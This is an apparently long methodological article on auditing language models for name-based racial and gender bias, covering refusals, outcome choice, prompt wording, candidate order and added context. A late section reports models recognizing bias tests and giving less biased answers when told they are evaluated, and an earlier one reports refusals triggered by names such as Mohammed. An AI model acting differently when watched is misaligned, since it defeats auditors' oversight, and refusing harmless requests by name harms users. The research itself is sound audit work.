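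Six differences remained significant after a milder correction, applied within each model and outcome. All came from explicit labels and favored Black patients. Four were clinically negligible differences of 0.15 to 0.17 points in pain ratings. The other two were larger in practical terms. With reasoning on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to both Black men and Black women about 10 percentage points more often than to White men.

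The formula for the minimum detectable effect is misleading when a model's responses don't vary. In the study, Llama 3.3 70B offered an opioid in every response, so the standard error and the minimum detectable effect were both zero. Yet the study could still have missed a real effect. If a change of identity altered the answer in 6% of similar cases, a sample of 50 would miss all of them about one time in twenty.

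### How a cutoff changes the size of a gap

Suppose a model scores applicants, and one group's scores are 0.05 standard deviations higher on average for no good reason. That gap is close to the difference in hiring ratings that Vohra and Ravikiran found. If both groups' scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the effect on selection depends on the cutoff.

| Cutoff | Lower-scoring group selected | Higher-scoring group selected | Gap | Ratio |
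|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 50.0% | 52.0% | 2.0 points | 1.04 |
| Top 10% | 10.0% | 10.9% | 0.9 points | 1.09 |
| Top 1% | 1.00% | 1.14% | 0.14 points | 1.14 |

As the cutoff gets stricter, the gap in percentage points shrinks but the ratio grows. At the 1% cutoff, the same result is both a gap of about a seventh of a percentage point and a 14% advantage, so an audit should report both. The calculation is only approximate for models that give whole-number ratings, because many applicants tie at the cutoff.

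### Scale and shared models

Arcuschin and colleagues argue that gaps of 3 to 5 points matter because a widely used model may handle millions of applications, and a 3-point gap means about 30 decisions per 1,000. But the uncertainty in an estimate also grows with the number of applications. Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring gap of 0.2 points against Black names would mean 2,000 fewer interviews per million Black applicants, with an interval from 5,000 fewer to 2,000 more. Human recruiters also make millions of decisions, so scale alone doesn't show that a model does more harm than the people it replaces.

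A stronger concern is that many employers may use the same model. Suppose one applicant in a hundred loses an interview at each of ten employers because of their name. If the employers decide independently, hardly anyone loses more than one interview. If all ten use the same model with the same prompt and it gives the same answer each time, the same one in a hundred loses all ten. The average gap is the same, but the harm falls on fewer people and is much worse for each of them.

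*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found that, among people in its pymetrics data who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten, more than chance would predict. In a large earlier experiment with fictitious applications to 108 companies, rejections were consistent with the companies deciding independently. The pymetrics models scored games and never saw names, so the pymetrics result is evidence about shared screening in general. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues for looking at who ultimately gets a job, because being screened out by several employers matters mainly if it changes that outcome.

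### Comparison with human gaps

Comparisons between model bias and human bias have to use the same units. Arcuschin and colleagues describe their effects of 2 to 5 percentage points as smaller than the 50% callback gap in the 2004 résumé experiment, but that 50% is a relative difference, and the absolute gap was 3.2 percentage points. The models' effects are therefore about as large as the human one in percentage points. They are probably smaller in relative terms, because 3 points is a smaller share of the total when a model accepts half of all applicants than when employers call back fewer than one in ten.

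The audit also has to be precise enough to compare models with clinicians. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients with abdominal pain in which 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. Study 1 could not exclude gaps of that size, so it can't show that the models treat patients more equally than clinicians do. Study 2 excluded an 11-point gap in most of its comparisons. Even then, the human and model figures aren't directly comparable, because the real patients' cases differed in more than sex, while the models judged otherwise identical texts.

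### Does a gap of less than one point matter?

Those who would disregard such a gap can argue that other choices affect people far more. In Study 2, the share of responses giving a White man the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% depending on the model and its settings. A hospital that focused on removing a half-point racial gap could overlook a much larger problem. A gap this small may also depend on the particular names or prompt, and disappear with others.

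The opposing argument is that a racial gap consistently disadvantages one group, unlike variation between models. Small gaps can also accumulate. If a hiring process has five stages and passes 50% of one group and 49% of another at each, the second group is about 10% less likely to reach the end. And many people think it is wrong to reject even one applicant because of race, especially when an employer could avoid it by removing names from the files.

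Researchers can test the objection about names and prompts by repeating the comparison with new names, new cases and reworded prompts. If a half-point gap keeps its direction across all of these, there is good reason to act on it, particularly where the cutoff is strict or removing the name has no drawbacks. If the direction changes with the names, there is no stable group effect to correct, although individual applicants may still lose out because of their names.

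## Refusals, unreadable answers and the choice of outcome

A model sometimes declines to answer, or answers in a form the auditor's software can't read. Researchers often drop these cases, which does no harm if they are unrelated to the name. But if the name affects who gets an answer, the remaining cases are no longer comparable, even though the researcher assigned the names at random.

Suppose the charity sends the rental model 1,000 requests with White names and 1,000 with Black names. The model refuses 2% of the first group and 6% of the second, and answers "yes" to 60% of the remaining requests in each group.

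| | White names | Black names |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 588 | 564 |
| "No" | 392 | 376 |
| Refused | 20 | 60 |

The gap in approval rates is zero when refusals are excluded. But a refused applicant doesn't get a viewing, at least until a person steps in. If refusals count as "no", the approval rates are 58.8% and 56.4%, a gap of 2.4 points in favor of White names.

The charity might instead want to know what the model would have decided if it had answered every time. The data can only set limits on the gap in that case. If every refused White applicant would have got a "no" and every refused Black applicant a "yes", the gap would be 58.8 − 62.4 = −3.6 points. In the opposite case it would be 60.8 − 56.4 = +4.4 points. The range is as wide as the two refusal rates added together, so collecting more requests doesn't narrow it.

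The clearest finding in these data is the 4-point refusal gap (standard error 0.9), which an audit that dropped the refusals would miss.

Dropping refusals can also create a gap. For example, a model might approve 500 strong files 80% of the time and 500 weak ones 40% of the time, whatever the name. If it refuses a tenth of the weak files under Black names only, the approval rate among answers rises to 580/950, or 61.1%, for Black names, against 60% for White names. The model then seems to favor Black applicants, but only because it refused some of their weak files. Dropping a file under both names whenever either version is refused would remove this false gap, but it would still hide the refusals.

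Political scientists call this problem post-treatment bias. Coppock (2019), in *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments*, points out that the name on a letter affects whether someone replies, which complicates any comparison of the quality of the replies. *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment* (2019) lists dropping participants who fail a manipulation check as a common mistake. An auditor therefore shouldn't discard the files in which the model failed to recognize a name as Black.

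### Refusals that differ by name or group

Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024), in *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, gave the Llama 2 models harmless sentences to complete, such as "[NAME] got into the plane to", and changed only the name. They labeled more than 20,000 responses by hand. The largest model refused 44% of the time, and 9% of all responses were refusals that contained a harmful assumption. The model suggested an art class when asked what John had signed his kids up to do, but when the name was Mohammed, it refused to suggest activities that might promote violence. Because the refusals were polite, an automatic toxicity classifier rated every response as non-toxic.

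Those models date from 2023, but names still affect whether some newer models answer. When Pipal and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to classify North Carolina voters by race, it gave no usable label for 75.0% of Black voters, 67.5% of White, 29.4% of Asian and 18.2% of Hispanic voters. It answered "unknown" mostly for older Black voters, so the people it did label as Black were too young on average. The real age gap between White and Black voters was 4.3 years, and Haiku's labels overstated it by 6.0 years. Because the researchers knew everyone's race, they could attribute 4.4 years of the error to which voters Haiku left out and the rest to wrong labels. Weighting the labeled voters by race wouldn't fix the selection error, because the selection happened within each race.

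Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, tested how counting refusals changes an audit's results. They asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 requests about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, while the other two models never refused. Nationality may not be the only cause of the difference, since mentioning North Korea might also trigger rules about sanctions.

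The researchers then scored all the responses, including refusals, for bias with word lists, a toxicity classifier and four language models acting as judges. Most of these tools scored a polite refusal as unbiased, so including refusals made the group that was refused more often appear to be treated better. Without refusals, one judge flagged responses about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as those about Americans. Including refusals lowered the ratio to 2.03. The result from one word list moved in the opposite direction, but only because its software split "can't" into two pieces and "can" was on the list.

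How much refusals matter depends heavily on the model and the task, and also on how the prompt signals identity. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, told 16 open models to answer as a member of some group, such as a Black or Muslim person. The models refused 14.7% of requests to judge whether a text was offensive, but only 1.4% of logic questions. The assigned identity mattered less in more capable models. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that stating an identity explicitly raised refusal rates in two small models, whereas writing the request in dialect brought them close to zero.

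### Detecting and reporting refusals

Small details of the software can change the measured refusal gap. Kashif and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases like "I can't", but their first version matched only the straight apostrophe. In their second set of prompts, it missed 20 refusals with a curly apostrophe, all about North Koreans. Fixing the search raised the ratio of refusal rates from 1.15 to 1.76.

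A second model can catch refusals that have no standard phrase, but people need to check its labels. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models refuse to help people of some nationalities gain power. It counted a response as a refusal if nothing significant in it advanced the request, so partial help after a warning was not a refusal. The judge model agreed with the majority of human raters on 88% of 60 test responses.

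Martorell and colleagues measure bias as (b − c)/(b + c), where b counts the requests whose outcome moves toward refusal when the identities change, and c counts those whose outcome moves away from it. This leaves out requests whose outcome doesn't change, so the measure can be large even when the gap in refusal rates is tiny. With b = 15 and c = 5 in 1,000 requests, the measure is 0.5 but the gap is one percentage point, so a report should give both.

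*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the shares of full refusals, partial refusals and full answers separately for each group. A name audit can report these shares, add a fourth for unreadable answers, and then give the gap between groups among the answers, along with the limits calculated above.

### The emergency-dispatch audit

In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) exclude refusals from their main analysis but report them separately. Eleven models read invented emergency calls and chose one of five priority levels, from OMEGA (no police response) to ECHO (an immediate specialized response). The calls came in 15 pairs, each in English and Chinese. In most pairs, the two versions differed in an explicit description rather than a name, such as whether the caller said the suspect was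 a Black man. Each model received each version 30 times in each language, for 19,800 responses.

When a response wasn't just one of the five levels, GPT-4o-mini extracted the level or marked the response as refused or unclear. Refused and unclear responses made up 0.1% of the total in the religion and gender pairs and 0.4% in the race pairs, or about 26 of 6,600 responses. Even if those 26 all came from the same version of the calls, they could move that version's average by only about 0.03 levels. They could matter more for a single model and call, where each version has only 30 responses. The article charts missing responses for each version, so readers can check whether the description affected how often responses were missing.

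In six of the 15 pairs, all about violence in progress, the models almost always chose DELTA, the second-highest level, whatever the description. The average difference in these pairs, ignoring direction, was 0.015 levels, compared with 0.207 in the other nine. Guey and colleagues conclude that bias appears mainly when the right priority is unclear. This fits the final decisions, but at temperature 0 a small drop in the probability of DELTA would not have changed them.

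This resembles a ceiling effect, in which responses bunch at the top of a scale and leave no room for a difference to show. An auditor can avoid it by including borderline cases or by comparing token probabilities, if the provider reveals them.

### Six ways to measure the same decisions

The choice of outcome can determine whether an audit finds a gap. In this invented example, a hiring model assesses four applications, each under a White name and a Black name. Each cell gives the result for the White name first.

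| Outcome | Application 1 | Application 2 | Application 3 | Application 4 | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | 99% / 98% | 90% / 85% | 60% / 52% | 30% / 25% | 4.75 points |
| Log-odds of "yes" | 4.60 / 3.89 | 2.20 / 1.73 | 0.41 / 0.08 | −0.85 / −1.10 | 0.44 |
| Answer at temperature 0 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes | no / no | 0 |
| Rating out of 10 | 10 / 10 | 9 / 8 | 7 / 7 | 5 / 5 | 0.25 |
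| Suggested salary | $95,000 / $95,000 | $80,000 / $78,000 | $70,000 / $5,800 | $60,000 / $60,000 | $16,550 |
| Another model's score for the written assessment | 92 / 89 | 84 / 81 | 71 / 68 | 58 / 55 | 3 |

The yes-or-no answers show no gap, although every probability is lower under the Black name, because none of the changes crosses 50%.

Log-odds give the most weight to near-certain cases. They change most in Application 1, where the probability falls by only one point, because the chance of rejection doubles from 1% to 2%. Log-odds are therefore good for detecting bias that a ceiling would hide, but a poor guide to how many people lose an interview. Ratings lose information because Application 1 gets the top rating under both names, and whole numbers hide small differences in the other applications.

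Almost all of the salary gap comes from one answer. For Application 3, the model probably gave a monthly salary of $5,800, which is $69,600 a year. Using the annual figure reduces the average gap from $16,550 to $600. Taking logarithms, a common treatment for salary data, wouldn't fix this, because $5,800 would still be far from the other values. The auditor should decide how to handle wrong units and extreme values before seeing the results, and apply the rule without knowing which name each answer belongs to. A median is less sensitive to such errors, but it can miss a real gap that affects only a few applicants.

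The last row shows a biased judge. If the written assessments are identical except for the name, and the judge scores each one 3 points lower when the name is Black, the entire gap comes from the judge. Researchers can prevent this bias by removing names and pronouns before scoring, and detect it by scoring identical texts under both names.

Judges can also disagree about the same texts. On Kashif and colleagues' first set of prompts, the ratios ranged from about 1 to 4.96 depending on the judge, before refusals were included. The ratios near 1 came from two judges that flagged almost every response, which left little room for a difference between groups.

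### A million résumé summaries

*Bias in the Tails*, by Huy Nghiem and colleagues, is the largest test of how names affect free text in hiring. The researchers built 1,073 artificial résumés from official US job descriptions and matched them with real job postings. Four models summarized each résumé under eight names, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders. Every summary had three factual sentences and a fourth on how well the applicant suited the job. The models ran at temperature 0 with two random seeds and produced 982,656 summaries.

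The first filter removed summaries with the wrong format or a leaked name, which made up between 4.03% and 4.10% of each group's summaries. The researchers then dropped all eight versions of a case if any was missing, which left 928,568 summaries. Keeping only complete sets ensures that every group's average covers the same résumés and jobs. Similar dropout rates alone would not ensure this, because different kinds of résumé could have dropped out of each group.

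The average differences were negligible. Sentiment differed between groups by at most 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the factual sentences stayed largely accurate under every name.

Nghiem and colleagues found the variation in the extremes of the fourth sentence's "agency" scores, which measure how strongly the wording presents the applicant as taking initiative. They called a difference extreme if it was larger than 95% of the differences between two runs with the same name. For Gemma, changing the name produced an extreme difference about 8 or 9% of the time, compared with 5% for reruns. Llama and Qwen showed smaller increases, and GPT-4o-mini almost none. The changes went in both directions about equally often, a pattern the researchers call symmetric instability.

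Large differences in the score didn't always reflect large differences in the text. In one pair, the score was 0.08 for a summary that mentioned "the ability to direct staff" and 0.90 for one that mentioned "staff management", a difference in wording that a recruiter might not notice.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini and Gemma rate applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10. The table shows how much the same applicant's ratings varied across the eight names when Gemma had written the summaries.

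| What the judge read | Average range, GPT-4o-mini | Range of 2 or more | Average range, Gemma | Range of 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full résumé | 0.53 | 5.4% | 0.35 | 8.1% |
| Fourth sentence only | 0.74 | 14.0% | 0.71 | 20.6% |
| Whole summary | 0.47 | 5.9% | 0.42 | 8.3% |

Ratings varied much more when the judge saw only the fourth sentence, but few employers would hire that way. Ratings of whole summaries were about as stable as ratings of the résumés themselves. When judges read the résumés, there were small differences between groups, and GPT-4o-mini rated White men's names among the lowest. These differences disappeared when judges read the summaries, probably because 99.6% of the summaries left out the applicant's first name and none included the last name.

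### Is instability a harm without a group gap?

Nghiem and colleagues argue that if changing only the name changes the score, the system violates counterfactual fairness, the principle that a decision should be the same if the person had belonged to another group. They also cite the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman on the harm of systematically excluding people for arbitrary reasons. An applicant who loses a job because of a name isn't compensated when someone else in the same group gains one.

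That argument is sound if the name causes the change, but the evidence that it does is weak. Between 72% and 88% of the cases with an extreme difference between names also had an extreme difference between reruns, compared with about 20% of cases overall. Most of the affected résumés were therefore unstable even without a name change. The ratings in the table have no rerun baseline, so part of their range may be unrelated to names.

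The rerun baseline for the summaries is also very low, because at temperature 0 two runs differ only through small computing irregularities. Any edit to the prompt might produce a larger difference than that. Swapping two names from the same group would test this, but the study has no such swap. Names of the same race produced fewer extreme differences than names of different races in most comparisons, but they also shared a surname, so the swap changed less of the text.

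Symmetric instability can still harm individuals. At temperature 0, an unlucky combination of name and résumé may get the same low score every time, from every employer that uses the same model and prompt. But if replacing Emily with Anne has as much effect as replacing Emily with Lakisha, the problem is arbitrariness, not racial bias, and removing names would still leave applicants exposed to equally arbitrary effects of other wording. Nghiem and colleagues suggest running each application twice under the same name and sending the unstable ones to a person, which works whether the problem is arbitrariness or bias.

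## Prompt wording, rating versus ranking, and the order of candidates

So far in the rental audit, the charity has asked the model about one applicant at a time, always in the same words. The charity could also reword the question, ask for a rating instead of a "yes", or show the model several applicants together and ask it to rank them. Each of these choices can change the measured gap, and some researchers think they explain why audits of the same models have reached opposite conclusions.

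### Wording

Rewording the prompt often changes how many applicants a model approves. This changes the gap that a name-substitution study measures only if the new wording affects one group more than the other, which statisticians call an interaction. If approvals rise from 60% to 70% for both groups, for example, the gap stays the same.

Most evidence that wording matters comes from tests of stereotypes, not names. In *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024) gave twelve models, all now old, 2,016 questions about men and women. In one, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model has to identify the secretary. The bias score runs from −100 to 100, with positive scores for stereotypical answers. They tried nine prompt formats with the same meaning, some differing only in whether the answer options had capital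 or small letters.

Each model's highest and lowest scores were 5 to 12 points apart when the text didn't reveal the answer and 13 to 34 points apart when it did. These gaps exaggerate the effect of a typical change in format, because they compare the extremes of nine scores. The format also affected which models looked most biased. For questions with no answer in the text, the correlation between the models' scores under two formats ranged from −0.18 to 0.77, depending on the pair of formats.

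Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, tested whether results change when a prompt resembles a bias test. Six open models chose pronouns for people with features such as a moustache or long hair. Some prompts asked for the "word" that comes to mind, and others for the "gendered pronoun". Some included instructions, while others were plain sentences to continue. Mentioning gender or adding instructions generally made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. When the researchers made gender more prominent in two published bias tests, the scores changed significantly and sometimes reversed.

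Part of this shift may be a reasonable response to a different question, since asking for a "gendered pronoun" is not the same as asking for a "word". Gao and Kreiss don't conclude that the models knew they were being tested. The models may instead have learned from their training text that passages resembling bias tests tend to contain neutral answers.

### A wording effect caused by the assignment of names

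Vohra and Ravikiran measured the interaction between wording and race directly by rerunning part of their hiring audit with two paraphrased instructions. In this side experiment, mentioned earlier, Black names seemed to lose 0.32 points because the researchers had assigned them to weaker applications.

A researcher can easily confound race with application by accident. Suppose they pair 12 applications with 40 names by going down both lists together, returning to the top of each list when it runs out. Because 12 and 40 are both divisible by 4, application 1 gets only names 1, 5, 9 and so on. If the name list cycles through four racial groups, all of those names belong to the same group.

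A common factor of this kind tied race to particular applications in Vohra and Ravikiran's schedule. Under the original wording, applications assigned to Black names had an average rating of 2.96, compared with 3.39 for those assigned to White names. On shared applications, the 95% intervals for both wording effects were within 0.08 points of zero. A new run that gave every application the same number of names from each group confirmed this. Researchers can catch the problem by checking that each group's applications have similar ratings under the original prompt, and should repeat the check for every subsample.

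### How order can create a gap

When a prompt contains two applicants, one has to come first. Suppose a model ignores race but picks the first applicant 60% of the time, and White names come first in 60% of the trials. White names then win

0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.52

or 52% of the time. They win 36% of all trials from first place and 16% from second place. With 10,000 trials, 52% is four standard errors from an even split, so the audit would report a highly significant racial preference that doesn't exist.

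Counterbalancing prevents this by giving each group every position equally often. If White names come first in exactly half the trials, they are chosen 50% of the time, however strongly the model favors the first position. Randomizing the order also works on average, but in a small study one group can come first more often by chance.

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, asked 22 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, to choose the better of two job candidates. Each model saw a job description and two AI-written résumés for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so each gender appeared once on each résumé and once in each position. The study covered 70 professions, with ten job descriptions each, and produced 30,690 usable decisions.

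The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time and the first candidate 63.5% of the time. Because the design is balanced, a woman must have won about 70% of the time when listed first and about 43% when listed second. A study that always listed the man first would therefore have found a preference for men.

All 22 models chose women significantly more often, and 21 significantly favored the candidate listed first. Rozado tests the shares of men and women chosen as if they were separate samples, although one is 100% minus the other, and this inflates the test statistic by about 40%. With this corrected, the overall preference for women would still be about 24 standard errors from parity, but the weakest results for individual models may not be significant.

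Labels can have a similar effect. When Rozado replaced the men's names with "Candidate A" and the women's with "Candidate B", the models picked Candidate A 52.3% of the time. The prompts no longer revealed anyone's gender, yet the results seemed to favor men. The apparent preference for men disappeared when each label stood for men and women equally often.

### Position effects that hide a preference

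Counterbalancing makes a comparison fair, but a strong position effect can still hide a real preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, a 2026 analysis of how models choose between human and AI-written texts, notes that a model always picking the first text scores 50% on every comparison. In the 27 runs it examined, order decided between 8% and 84% of the pairs, with a median of 40%. If order decides 40% of the charity's pairs and White names win 60% of the rest, their overall win rate is only 56% (0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 60%).

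Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, give a more extreme example. They asked models whether the first of two sentences was more stereotypical than the second. In one case, the average probability of identifying the stereotypical sentence was 1.00 in one order and 0.005 in the other. These average to about 0.50, the same as for a model that can't tell the sentences apart, so a report should give the results for each order as well as the average.

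### Latin squares

Four applicants can appear in 24 different orders, but a Latin square balances their positions with only four. It is a grid in which each group appears once in every row and once in every column. A Graeco-Latin square balances a second factor as well, such as the rental file. Here is one for the charity, with a row for each prompt:

| Prompt | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
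| 1 | White, file 1 | Black, file 2 | Hispanic, file 3 | Asian, file 4 |
| 2 | Black, file 3 | White, file 4 | Asian, file 1 | Hispanic, file 2 |
| 3 | Hispanic, file 4 | Asian, file 3 | White, file 2 | Black, file 1 |
| 4 | Asian, file 2 | Hispanic, file 1 | Black, file 4 | White, file 3 |

Each group gets every position once and every file once, and each file gets every position once, so the average rank of the White names doesn't depend on the quality of the files or on a general advantage of coming first. But the square doesn't balance which group follows which. White names come directly before Black names twice but never directly before Hispanic names, which could matter if a strong applicant makes the next one look worse. Using several squares reduces this problem. An unreadable answer also upsets the balance, so the analysis should still adjust for position and file.

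### Ratings, forced choices and ties

Women's advantage in Rozado's study nearly disappeared when the same models rated each résumé separately on a scale from 1 to 10. Women scored 0.09 standard deviations higher, and no individual model showed a significant difference after correction. A side-by-side comparison may draw more attention to gender. It also magnifies weak preferences, because a model that would give two similar résumés an 8 still has to choose one.

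In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) compared models' choices with and without the option to declare a tie. The résumés had no names but suggested an ethnic background through activities and interests. When ties were allowed, seven of nine models tied at least 94% of the pairs. Without that option, the models strongly favored the first candidate, and the selection rate for minority backgrounds was as low as 0.39 times that of an Anglo comparison group.

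Chen and Xiao call this ratio spurious because it disappears once ties are allowed, but that conclusion may go too far. If each pair appeared in both orders, position alone couldn't have produced the ratio. A tie option can also hide a slight preference that would decide the outcome when an employer has only one interview to offer. The audit should allow ties if the real system does.

### The claim that ranking reverses the bias

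Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, argues that differences in format explain much of the disagreement between audits. The study gave 14 models requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, written by hand and modeled on crowdfunding appeals. The requesters' names signaled race and gender. The models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked groups of requests, or divided $10,000 among them.

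The table shows the differences from White names, with 95% intervals. Positive numbers favor the minority group.

| Names | Rating, in points | Ranking, in positions |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) | No clear difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | −0.044 (−0.090 to +0.002) |
| Asian | +0.05 (0.005 to 0.09) | −0.067 (−0.116 to −0.017) |

The evidence for a reversal rests mainly on Asian names, the only group for which both intervals exclude zero. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the analysis doesn't account for variation between names and used only five names for each combination of race and gender. Format can't explain all the disagreement in earlier research, since studies that showed models one applicant at a time have found bias in both directions.

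In the transparent version of the money task, the requests were identical except for the names, and most models gave everyone the same amount. In the disguised version, each name came with a different story, and a Graeco-Latin square balanced names and stories across prompts. The average racial gap, ignoring its direction, was $36 in the transparent version and $121 in the disguised one.

Lukk concludes that transparent tests understate bias, but random variation could explain much of the increase from transparent to disguised prompts. When the average ignores the direction of each gap, random differences add to it instead of canceling out. If amounts varied by about $1,000 for reasons unrelated to race, the 120 disguised prompts per model would produce an average gap of roughly $100 even without any bias. Running the test with different stories but names from only one group would show how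 much of the $121 is noise.

### Testing the reversal in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They used the same 40 full names as Lukk and 12 profiles per domain from Morla and colleagues' benchmark. They sent 40,726 requests to Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. The models rated single profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked groups of four with ties allowed.

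In their main test, fixed in advance, the researchers examined whether the difference between Black and White names in hiring changed between rating and ranking. The estimated change was +0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.17. They also planned 36 comparisons, covering three domains, three formats, and four contrasts (Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones, and women's names with men's). None was significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

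The ratings are still weak evidence of a small advantage for Black names, in the same direction as Lukk's result. The estimated advantage was 0.047 points in hiring (0.002 to 0.092) and 0.045 in lending (0.016 to 0.074), but only 0.003 in triage. The lending result has a p-value of about 0.003, but the smallest of 36 p-values must be below 0.0014 to pass the correction on its own. A small advantage is therefore possible but not established.

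For the hiring ratings, the equivalence test rules out an advantage for Black names above 0.084 points, just under the 0.090 that Lukk found. The original ranking data were too imprecise for such a test, so Vohra and Ravikiran collected 600 more groups of four after seeing the first results, which they disclosed. The combined data gave an estimate of +0.008 positions and rule out a ranking penalty for Black names above 0.052 positions.

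The margin for that test was 0.067 positions, the size of Lukk's ranking penalty for Asian names. But the extended test compared Black and White names, and Lukk had found no ranking penalty for Black names. For Asian names in hiring, the estimated change between formats was −0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.29 to +0.24. That interval easily includes a reversal of the size Lukk reported, roughly 0.1 standard deviations, so the study provides little evidence about the group for which the original reversal was clearest.

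The ranking results for lending and triage are less precise. The smallest effects the study could reliably detect were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, both well above 0.067. The analysis showed the same limitation with the planted disparities described earlier, clearly recovering only the two larger ones.

Vohra and Ravikiran also reran the original aid requests on their five models. They found an Asian ranking penalty of 0.064 positions and a Black rating advantage of 0.193 points. These effects were in the same directions as before, but both intervals included zero. The reversal might be specific to requests for aid. It might also depend on Lukk's rule against ties, which Vohra and Ravikiran did not use.

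The clearest effect in the rankings came from the order of applicants. Those listed first gained 0.11 positions (0.03 to 0.18), or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of race or gender was 0.049 standard deviations. Vohra and Ravikiran caution that the data don't show which effect is larger, because the interval for the difference between them runs from −0.167 to +0.057 standard deviations.

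### When a model recognizes the test

A model that recognizes a bias test may answer more carefully than in normal use. *Value Leakage*, a 2026 study of how models' values affect their answers, tested this by telling models in a donation task that the prompt was part of an evaluation. This greatly reduced the measured bias. Without being told, most models showed few signs of recognizing the test.

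Vohra and Ravikiran compared four kinds of ranking prompt to see when models recognize a test and when they give tied ranks. In a separate session, they showed each model the request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for, with or without a list of possible answers.

| Applicants in the prompt | Tied | Called a fairness test, with a list | Called a fairness test, without a list |
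|---|---|---|---|
| Same profile, names from different races | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Same profile, different hobbies or neighborhoods | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different profiles, names from different races | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different profiles, names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models tied every set of identical profiles, so these prompts could not reveal a preference between names. They also tied applicants who differed only in a hobby or neighborhood. A tie is the sensible answer when the instructions allow it and no relevant detail differs, so the ties don't show that the models recognized a test of racial bias and hid their preferences. Because the models called both kinds of prompt a fairness test equally often, the experiment can't separate the effect of recognizing a test from the effect of seeing identical profiles.

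This also weakens one of Lukk's arguments. Models rarely split money equally between people whose requests differed only in their reason for needing it, and Lukk takes this as a sign that equal splitting is specific to race and gender. But the reason someone needs money, unlike a name or a hobby, is relevant to the decision.

The last two columns show how strongly measured recognition depends on the question. When given a list of options, the models called 74% of the prompts with names from one group a fairness test, although these prompts didn't compare races or genders. Offering "a test of fairness" as an option probably suggested the answer. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that a question chosen because it detects recognition well in one model can perform close to chance on another.

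Prompts with a single profile, as in the charity's original audit, seem less likely to reveal that they are a test. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, the models never called prompts without a list a fairness test. When prompts included a list, the share called a fairness test ranged from 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

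## How added context changes name effects

Many name-substitution studies give the model far less information than a real decision-maker would have. If a name matters only because the model has little other information, the gap should shrink once the prompt includes a price, a résumé or a work history. It mostly did in one well-known study, but in another, adding details about the employer led to gaps that had not appeared with simpler prompts.

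### From a bare prompt to a price guide

Salinas and colleagues wrote 14 requests for a numerical estimate, each in three versions, for a total of 42 prompts. In the request about a bicycle, the low-context version gave only the seller's name, the high-context version added that the bicycle was a 2021 Trek Verve 3 Disc, and the numeric version also included a price-guide value of $500. They used 40 names, with ten first names for each combination of race and gender, and gave all the White names the surname Becker and all the Black names the surname Washington.

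The table shows GPT-4's average suggested offers. A positive gap means a higher offer to sellers with White names.

| Item | Context | Black names | White names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Low | $74 | $154 | $80 |
| | High | $338 | $342 | $4 |
| | Numeric | $394 | $394 | $0 |
| Car | Low | $16,410 | $18,718 | $2,308 |
| | High | $8,175 | $8,199 | $24 |
| | Numeric | $12,315 | $12,461 | $146 |
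| House | Low | $351,640 | $348,488 | −$3,152 |
| | High | $275,710 | $302,528 | $26,818 |
| | Numeric | $449,412 | $449,675 | $263 |

Most of the bicycle gap came from White men, who got an average offer of $226. Black men got $86, White women $81 and Black women $61.

For the house, by contrast, the description created a gap that the bare prompt didn't have. Some of GPT-4's answers included an explicit assumption that the White seller lived in a neighborhood with higher prices per square foot. Only the numeric version brought the gap close to zero for all three items.

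In one case, adding context created a gap. GPT-4 gave city council candidates a 43% chance of winning under both sets of names, but when the prompt added that the candidate had raised $300,000, the figures were 45% for Black names and 52% for White names. Not every gap favored White names. In the low-context version, GPT-4 offered software developers with Black names $1,340 more than those with White names.

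Salinas and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, PaLM-2, Llama-3 70B and Mistral Large, and reported broadly similar results. GPT-4o's bicycle gap fell from $31 with low context to $9 with high context, then reversed to $3 with the price guide. Its house gap fell from about $11,000 with the description to $1,917 with the listed value. The city council gap did not recur, so it may have been a quirk of GPT-4.

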